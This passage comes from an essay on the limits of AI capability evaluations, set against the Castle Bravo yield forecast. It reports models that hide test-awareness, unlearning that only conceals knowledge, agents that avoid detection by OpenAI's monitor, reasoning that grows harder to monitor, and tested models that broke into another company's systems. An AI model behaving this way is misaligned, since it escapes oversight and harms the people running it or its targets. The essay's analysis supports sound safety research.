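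Researchers can measure these success rates only because they planted the flaw themselves. Nobody knows whether flaws that arise by accident are easier or harder to find. The audits also mostly target bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. They could well have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update, but they are not designed to find a skill such as codebreaking.

### Listing hazards systematically

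Evaluators can also list threats more systematically. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows the nuclear industry's method of working through what could go wrong. It raises the concern that AI assessors keep returning to the same familiar risks, so it starts from four broad features of an AI system: its capabilities, the subjects it knows about, its affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do) and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors divide each feature into narrower ones, over five levels, until they reach specific hazards.

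The assessor also looks at combinations. The AI companies' frameworks had no separate entry for cryptanalysis, but someone who considered mathematical reasoning, knowledge of cryptography, several days of computing time and an effect on secure communications together would have thought of it fairly easily.

The same approach might have helped with lithium at Los Alamos. A table with a row for each isotope and a column for each range of neutron energy would have had an empty space for lithium-7 and fast neutrons, which might have prompted someone to ask about it. The approach would have helped less with the fallout, because the forecasters had considered the debris in the stratosphere and entered its effect as zero, so their table would have looked complete.

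Even ten entries under each of the four features would give 10,000 combinations, far too many to investigate properly. The framework therefore aims for a sensible sample rather than a complete list. Assessors must judge which combinations are plausible, and people making that judgement tend to leave out things they don't expect.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop of specialists, raises a more basic difficulty with the nuclear method, which assumes that engineers can identify most of the ways a system might fail before it does. That assumption holds for pumps and valves, whose parts and operating conditions engineers know well. The paper still regards the adapted framework as a sound basis for further modelling, because it organises the space of hazards instead of starting from a few chosen scenarios.

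### Reading a model's internal activity

Evaluators might also find capabilities they have not thought of by looking inside a model instead of testing what it does. As a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which a person cannot read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method of translating activations into words. Two copies of the model are trained together. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information in the activations.

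This suits a search for the unexpected because nobody has to specify in advance what the description should mention. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors using the method found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. These cases were a reason to doubt other test results, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In a separate trial, AI agents with the tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it. Some succeeded without seeing the training data, which the human team that failed in the 2025 experiment had not seen either.

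However, the descriptions can be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require a description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, which takes time.

Researchers can also compare a model before and after further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this for individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, and found that it helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better than neurons at detecting harmful text. But nobody can label examples of a danger they have not thought of, so a weaker method that needs no labels may still be useful.

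Researchers tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, so an evaluator who only asked the model questions might conclude that it lacked the knowledge.

The prospects for interpretability are less clear than they were a few years ago. Researchers once hoped to explain everything a network does, which would in principle reveal any capability it had. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from that goal to problems it could make measurable progress on. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating internal activity, but the team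 does not yet consider its tools reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

### Estimating what remains unseen

After a long search, evaluators will want to know how much they have probably missed. A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing gives a partial answer. Biologists use it to estimate how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet caught.

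Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 prompts, chosen at random from the requests its users send, and sort each response into a kind of behaviour. The chance that the next response will be of a kind they have not seen is roughly

P(new) ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of probes and n₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds appeared exactly once in 1,000 probes, the chance is 1.2 per cent.

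This works because the next response is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 1,000 and compared with the other 999. The picked response differs in kind from all the others only if it is the sole example of its kind, which is true of 12 responses, or 1.2 per cent. The next response therefore has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being a new kind.

The estimate is rough. If another five kinds had appeared exactly twice, its standard error would be about half a percentage point, and the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 per cent. Evaluators could still track the estimate as they work. A fall from 6 per cent after the first few hundred probes to 1.2 per cent now would suggest that this way of searching was running out of new things to find.

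The formula holds only if the next probe comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Attackers make different requests than ordinary users do, and a model with new tools or a week to work may do things it never did in short conversations.

The formula also fails if evaluators apply it to the archive from automated capability discovery. The loop keeps tasks because they differ from earlier ones, so nearly every kind would appear only once, and the formula would estimate that almost everything remained unseen. Evaluators could use the loop to find kinds of behaviour, but they would need a separate random sample for the estimate.

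A small chance of something new does not mean a small danger. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 probes, but it would occur about ten times in a million uses. The estimated chance also depends on what evaluators count as a separate kind of behaviour. If they divided flattery into ten kinds, they would probably find more kinds that appeared only once.

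### Safeguards against a danger nobody has confirmed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had given any earlier model, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic was concerned that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if staff had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. Jared Kaplan told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but that it was close enough "that we can't rule it out".

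Under this rule, an inconclusive test left Anthropic with stronger safeguards. Usually a developer needs evidence of danger before it adds protection, so a poor test makes a release easier. Anthropic's rule protects against weak elicitation and badly chosen proxy tasks, as long as evaluators recognise that their results are uncertain.

A capability missing from the list would not have triggered safeguards, because nobody would have been asking how close the model was to that threshold. But some of the safeguards, once in place, would help with such a capability anyway. Anthropic introduced two sets. The first made it harder to use the model for attacks with those weapons, and would do little about anything else. The second made it harder to steal the model's weights, which helps whatever the model turns out to be capable of. This second set is like the spare fuel tubes at Hanford, which could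 make up for an absorber of any kind.

Protection of this sort costs money and annoys some users. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters of the type the company later used. The filters increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 per cent and made it refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests.

Developers can also prepare safeguards before an evaluation shows that they are needed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the safeguards because it expected to need them soon, although its best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. A developer without safeguards ready would have to delay releasing a model that needed them, and would be under more pressure to interpret an ambiguous result as showing that the model did not need them.

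The most serious objection concerns competition. The next major version of Anthropic's policy dropped a promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world might be less safe. That may be true, but a company can also use this argument to justify a smaller safety margin whenever its rivals have small ones. A margin for unknown dangers is especially vulnerable to the argument because its defenders cannot name the danger it guards against.

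### Staged release, monitoring and incident reports

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, in stages during 2019. It published the smallest version in February and the full one in November, after saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and outside researchers had to wait nine months to study the full model. The delay was unnecessary in hindsight, but a safety margin against an unknown danger will usually seem unnecessary afterward.

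A slower release would probably have helped with the flattering GPT-4o update, since users noticed the problem within days. Releasing it to only 1 per cent of users for the first week would still have reached about 5 million people, probably enough to reveal the problem while sparing the other 495 million.

Staged release can reveal almost any sort of unmodelled pathway, because users do things that evaluators never planned. It works best when the harm is visible, gradual and reversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The first users also may not be representative of later ones. The organisations that used Mythos to defend their software had little reason to explore what an attacker would try.

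Testing a model at release is too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company that built it, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. It points to an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final version, which is the one outsiders have usually tested.

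Monitoring can begin before release and continue afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes it as a way to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. The primer also warns that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

An automated monitor that searches for particular signs of trouble can miss signs that are not on its list. A monitor that flags anything unusual can catch more problems, but it gives reviewers more false alarms. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, since a program or a person has to examine what they do.

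Monitoring can also have simpler gaps. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes METR's tests of the system that OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. METR found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. It also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the tests began, so making the monitor more accurate would not have revealed anything in those runs. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

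Many monitors also rely on a model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. An unchanged monitor could therefore become less effective as models improve.

Incident reports allow one company to learn from another's surprises. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that Claude had taken in evaluations and internal use. Such a report mostly benefits other developers, while the company that publishes it is embarrassed, which is a good reason for regulators to require these reports. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should send a first report of a serious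 incident within 2 to 15 days of learning about it, depending on the harm. But by the definition of a serious incident, someone has usually been hurt or something has broken before the report is sent.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Companies have used outside testers for years. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let some of them apply their own methods to early versions of its models. For GPT-5, these testers examined long autonomous tasks, deception, planning for biology experiments and hacking, among other things. Outside testers may well find that a test was too weak, but the dangers they examined for GPT-5 were mostly ones that people already had in mind.

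Evaluators with wider access can ask what else the company should be testing. They can also look beyond a single model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whole companies, with access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a new model is about to come out.

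In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six staff have this access and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluators'. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

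In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but disagrees about an early warning threshold for automated research, which METR thinks the models may already have crossed. Readers cannot easily judge who is right about such questions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders must take much of the argument on trust.

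OpenAI announced its own programme in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers four organisations, whose terms differ:

- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, it can set its own priorities.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to subvert control during training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
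- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it is taking no payment and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

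METR's assignment comes closest to a search for something nobody anticipated. But all four projects are mainly about how models behave and whether safeguards work. None is specifically meant to look for a dangerous capability missing from OpenAI's framework.

Critics object that the access is too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx considers conversations with staff important because "They tell you what you're missing." An evaluator who sees only the documents and models on an agreed list may never learn what a worried engineer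 has noticed elsewhere.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the company has retreated from Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo Research's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

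Even with full access, evaluators can share a company's blind spots. Few organisations do this work, and many of their staff have read the same papers as the people they are checking. Full access also gives outsiders secrets that competitors and spies want, so companies have both legitimate and self-serving reasons to limit it.

### The EU's process for unlisted risks

The EU's Code of Practice is the clearest attempt to make developers look beyond a fixed list. Developers of the most capable models can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that do must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

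The Code requires developers to look for risks beyond the four it names. A developer starts with broad types of harm, such as harm to public health, public security or fundamental rights, and lists the risks its model might pose. It must consider what people know about similar models, including past incidents, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It then identifies which of these risks come from the model's advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale damage, and assesses them alongside the four named risks. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, so that evaluators have a chance to notice unexpected behaviour.

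Under its framework, by contrast, OpenAI tracks a capability only once someone has found a way to measure it. The EU process starts with harms and can include a risk that is still poorly measured, so it could catch a known danger that a company had left out because it was awkward to test. But someone, mostly the developer, still has to think of the danger. A company that looks half-heartedly will find few extra risks and have less work to do, unless the AI Office or an outside expert objects.

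Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the AI Act requires. Civil society groups complained that an earlier draft let developers choose whether to consider several risks, including large-scale discrimination. The final version addresses part of that complaint by requiring developers to consider fundamental rights when they draw up their list of risks, but they can still conclude that no such risk is serious enough to assess further.

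## How does an AI model differ from a bomb as an object of prediction?

The EU's Code of Practice leaves developers to judge how serious an unlisted risk could become. Castle Bravo's designers had an advantage in making that kind of judgement, because a bomb cannot release more energy than its fuel holds. They could use known physics to set an upper limit on the yield even if they were wrong about some of the details. The limit they sent to the task force in February 1954 roughly held.

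### No ceiling for ability

No accepted theory sets a ceiling on what an AI model can do, and the limits that are available are narrow. For example, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) fits curves to scores on six benchmarks as researchers take more samples, and projects where each score would level off. On five of the six, the projected ceiling is the highest score already observed.

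Each ceiling applies only to further samples drawn in the same way, and is "never a bound over all prompts". If it had to cover every possible prompt, the ceiling on a test with fixed answers would be 100 per cent, presumably because some prompt would give the answer away. A useful ceiling therefore has to leave some prompts out, and an attacker may find one of those.

Safety margins are also harder to set for an AI model. At Bikini, Ogle could use the known physics of blast to calculate how far away aircraft should stay if the yield was high. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), AI developers set their margins in months or in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computation. Nobody knows how to convert either into an amount of harm. In reply to Barnett and Thiergart's criticism of evaluations, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and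 Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins. This is sensible, but evaluators cannot tell how large a margin must be to count as conservative.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to estimate the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, which it calls the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton's supposed estimate of the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Compton's estimate is a poor precedent. The paper itself calls the story apocryphal, and the figure it gives, three in 100,000, is ten times the one Kent quotes. The physicists' actual argument rested on an energy balance, and no one has found anything similar for an AI system.

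### One explosion and many tests

A bomb test destroys the bomb and may hurt people, so the Castle forecasters had only six results to learn from. Evaluators can run the same AI model thousands of times, usually without harming anyone, and a developer can release it in stages and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This is the evaluators' greatest advantage over the forecasters, but a model, unlike a bomb, may recognise a test and behave differently.

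Repeated use also gives a rare failure more chances to occur. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* points out that the probability of keeping control falls exponentially if the danger keeps recurring. If developers built 100 powerful systems, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that none escaped would be about 37 per cent.

A developer can no longer withdraw a model once its weights are public. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that users can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards with further training. Nielsen cites researchers who spent a few hundred dollars on training that made an open model far more helpful with biological weapons. However, outsiders can test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one.

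The value of learning from failure depends on how bad the failure could be. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fermi may have been right to run his reactor in Chicago. If some unknown effect had appeared, the country might have had to abandon part of the city, but humanity would have survived to study the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect humanity to get a second attempt after a mistake with superhuman AI.

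### New tools for an old model

People keep adding to an AI model after its release, but not to a bomb once it is ready to fire. For example, better tools greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on a hacking test.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify a claim that an AI system is safe, uses GPT-2 as an example. GPT-2 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is difficult to rule out that later additions, such as better software around a model, could make AI systems dangerous. A developer who argues that a model is incapable of serious harm therefore needs to show a large margin of safety.

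That argument will also become harder to make. *Safety Cases* predicts that systems able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves across the internet and earn money online. Their developers would then have to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm. A good evaluation result can therefore stop being valid even if the model stays the same, a problem that the people who forecast Bravo's yield did not have.

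### From ability to harm

A 15-megaton explosion is destructive whoever sets it off, but an AI model's ability does harm only if defences are weak where someone uses it or where the model acts on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

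One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudster's email persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of malicious sites are better defences.

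Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. They assume that people can misuse any model, so they want tests to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that discovers a danger it cannot fix would have to admit that it knew about the danger when it released the model.

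Their essay is mainly about misuse and allows exceptions, such as a model that reproduces copyrighted text from memory. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that blanket statements do not help anyone decide where a given protection belongs.

The larger disagreement is about models that act on their own. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to a later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to remain in control, and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees, arguing that superintelligence is a real possibility and that controlling such a system would not be enough unless its aims were also acceptable.

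If a model can pursue its own aims, it does not need a malicious user to cause harm, and it can look for access and weak defences itself. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, which gives this argument some support. But they needed tools and a network connection to do it, so their surroundings mattered too.

A capability that evaluators miss may do no damage if defences hold, but evaluators must also predict whether a capability will lead to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method, partly borrowed from the nuclear power industry, that divides a path to harm into separate quantities and has experts estimate how each would change as models improve. Some quantities hardly change, because a better model cannot help attackers much with a step at which they already succeed almost every time. Experts using this method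 can still leave out a step or a whole path.

Predicting the harm from an AI model is more like predicting people's exposure to Bravo's fallout than predicting the bomb's yield. How much radiation people received depended on the wind, where they lived and how soon the task force evacuated them.

### Can evaluators borrow limits from engineering?

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that traditional safety engineers judge a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. People who work on the safety of the most advanced AI models usually consider what a model could do beyond any particular application, which makes it harder to say what a test should cover.

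Apollo Research argued in *We need a science of evals* (2024) that evaluations should mature as aircraft testing did. Aviation had informal standards by the middle of the twentieth century, and its safety rules relied increasingly on statistics after about 1960. Shoemakers, too, bend their products repeatedly to see when they wear out. By contrast, small changes to a question's format had shifted some language models' scores by as much as 76 percentage points. Apollo wanted evaluators to be able to say how much of the range of possible inputs a test covered, and to make claims such as "the chance of a bad outcome in normal use is below one in 10,000."

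Such a claim requires many trials. If evaluators see no bad outcome in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/*n*. They would need about 30,000 such trials to support a figure of one in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes an efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, to guide deployment decisions. Any such estimate still depends on which requests the evaluators expect the model to receive.

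One reader of Apollo's post objected that an airline needs to know that a plane can fly at least a certain distance, not the farthest it could ever fly. People who test for dangerous capabilities want to know the most that a model could do. A bomb is a better comparison than an aeroplane on this point, because the task force also needed to know the largest yield that Bravo could produce.

Another reader argued that few safety standards require proof that something can never happen. Engineers work out the conditions an aeroplane will meet, design it for those, and keep it out of others. The reader suggested limiting AI systems to known conditions in the same way, but said those conditions are harder to describe. A few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of what matters to an aeroplane, while people use language models in situations that differ in far more ways.

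Apollo's researchers replied that engineers do set useful limits. Engineers might show, for example, that within a certain temperature range a wing's material will break on average once in ten million miles of flight. The researchers agreed that AI might prove too varied for such limits, but thought evaluators should try to set them. They also expected people to treat results that showed no problems as evidence of safety, even if evaluators warned against it, so they thought evaluators needed to establish how strong that evidence was.

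*Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a related exchange, suggests as a compromise that evaluators could forecast a range for a model's capabilities and act if its 95 per cent upper bound crossed an agreed threshold. They would give up on strict guarantees, which would have to hold against elicitation methods that nobody has invented yet. This is more realistic, but the range would need a good record behind it, since the Castle forecasters also gave ranges and most of the results fell outside them.

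Evaluators can reasonably borrow the idea of a failure rate under stated conditions, as long as the developer can enforce those conditions. A developer cannot enforce them for a model whose weights are public. A failure rate also does not put a limit on what the model could do under other conditions, whereas the task force had that kind of limit for Bravo.

### Are nuclear comparisons misleading?

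*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the strongest general case against comparing AI with nuclear technology. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most politically important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. AI also has no ingredient like plutonium that a few countries can keep from everyone else. Advanced chips come closest, but people smuggle them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. Klyman and Piliero add that no clear line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists find medicines might also help someone make a poison.

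These are good reasons to doubt that an agency modelled on nuclear inspection would work for AI. They matter less for forecasting, because a forecast can leave something out whether or not anyone controls the ingredients. AI's generality makes the comparison more worrying, because the forecasters at Bikini had to predict one explosion and its fallout, while evaluators face an open-ended list of things that a model might do. It is more encouraging that AI's value increases gradually, since evaluators may notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak, though Barnett and Thiergart warn that early signs may not appear in time.

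*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack because this encourages all-or-nothing thinking. The comparison with Bravo could mislead people in this way, since someone who pictures an AI disaster as a single explosion may pay too little attention to harm that builds up slowly.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and defends comparing AI with nuclear technology. Hatz argues that a cautionary lesson does not require the two to be closely alike, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. This defence covers Bravo only when the account of the test is accurate, and many retellings are not. Hatz also repeats other researchers' warning that the nuclear age happened only once and cannot be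 rerun.

### Does every test leave something out?

A sceptic could say that the comparison with Bravo would discredit every test, since every test leaves something out. Carmakers cannot crash a car in every possible way, and a drug trial cannot include every kind of patient, yet people sensibly rely on crash tests and drug trials.

The objection is a good answer to the claim that capability evaluations are worthless because they are incomplete. But omissions are more dangerous in some fields than in others. Nielsen notes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Crashes are immediate and obvious, and they cost the industry billions of dollars, so companies look hard for whatever their tests missed. Companies had much less reason to look for harm from asbestos and cigarettes, which did their damage over decades, or from pollution, which mostly harms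 people who are not the polluter's customers.

Some AI failures are as visible as plane crashes. When Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, users quickly taught it racial slurs. Nielsen thinks the embarrassment helped push later developers to work on safety training. Other failures would be harder to see. A criminal who discovers a dangerous use for a model has good reason to keep it secret, and the victims may never have used the model.

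Carmakers and drug companies also have long records of how often products that passed their tests later proved dangerous, which help people judge how far to trust a pass. AI evaluators have only a few years of results, from models that keep becoming more capable. If the abilities they missed in earlier models did little harm, that may be because those models were not very capable.
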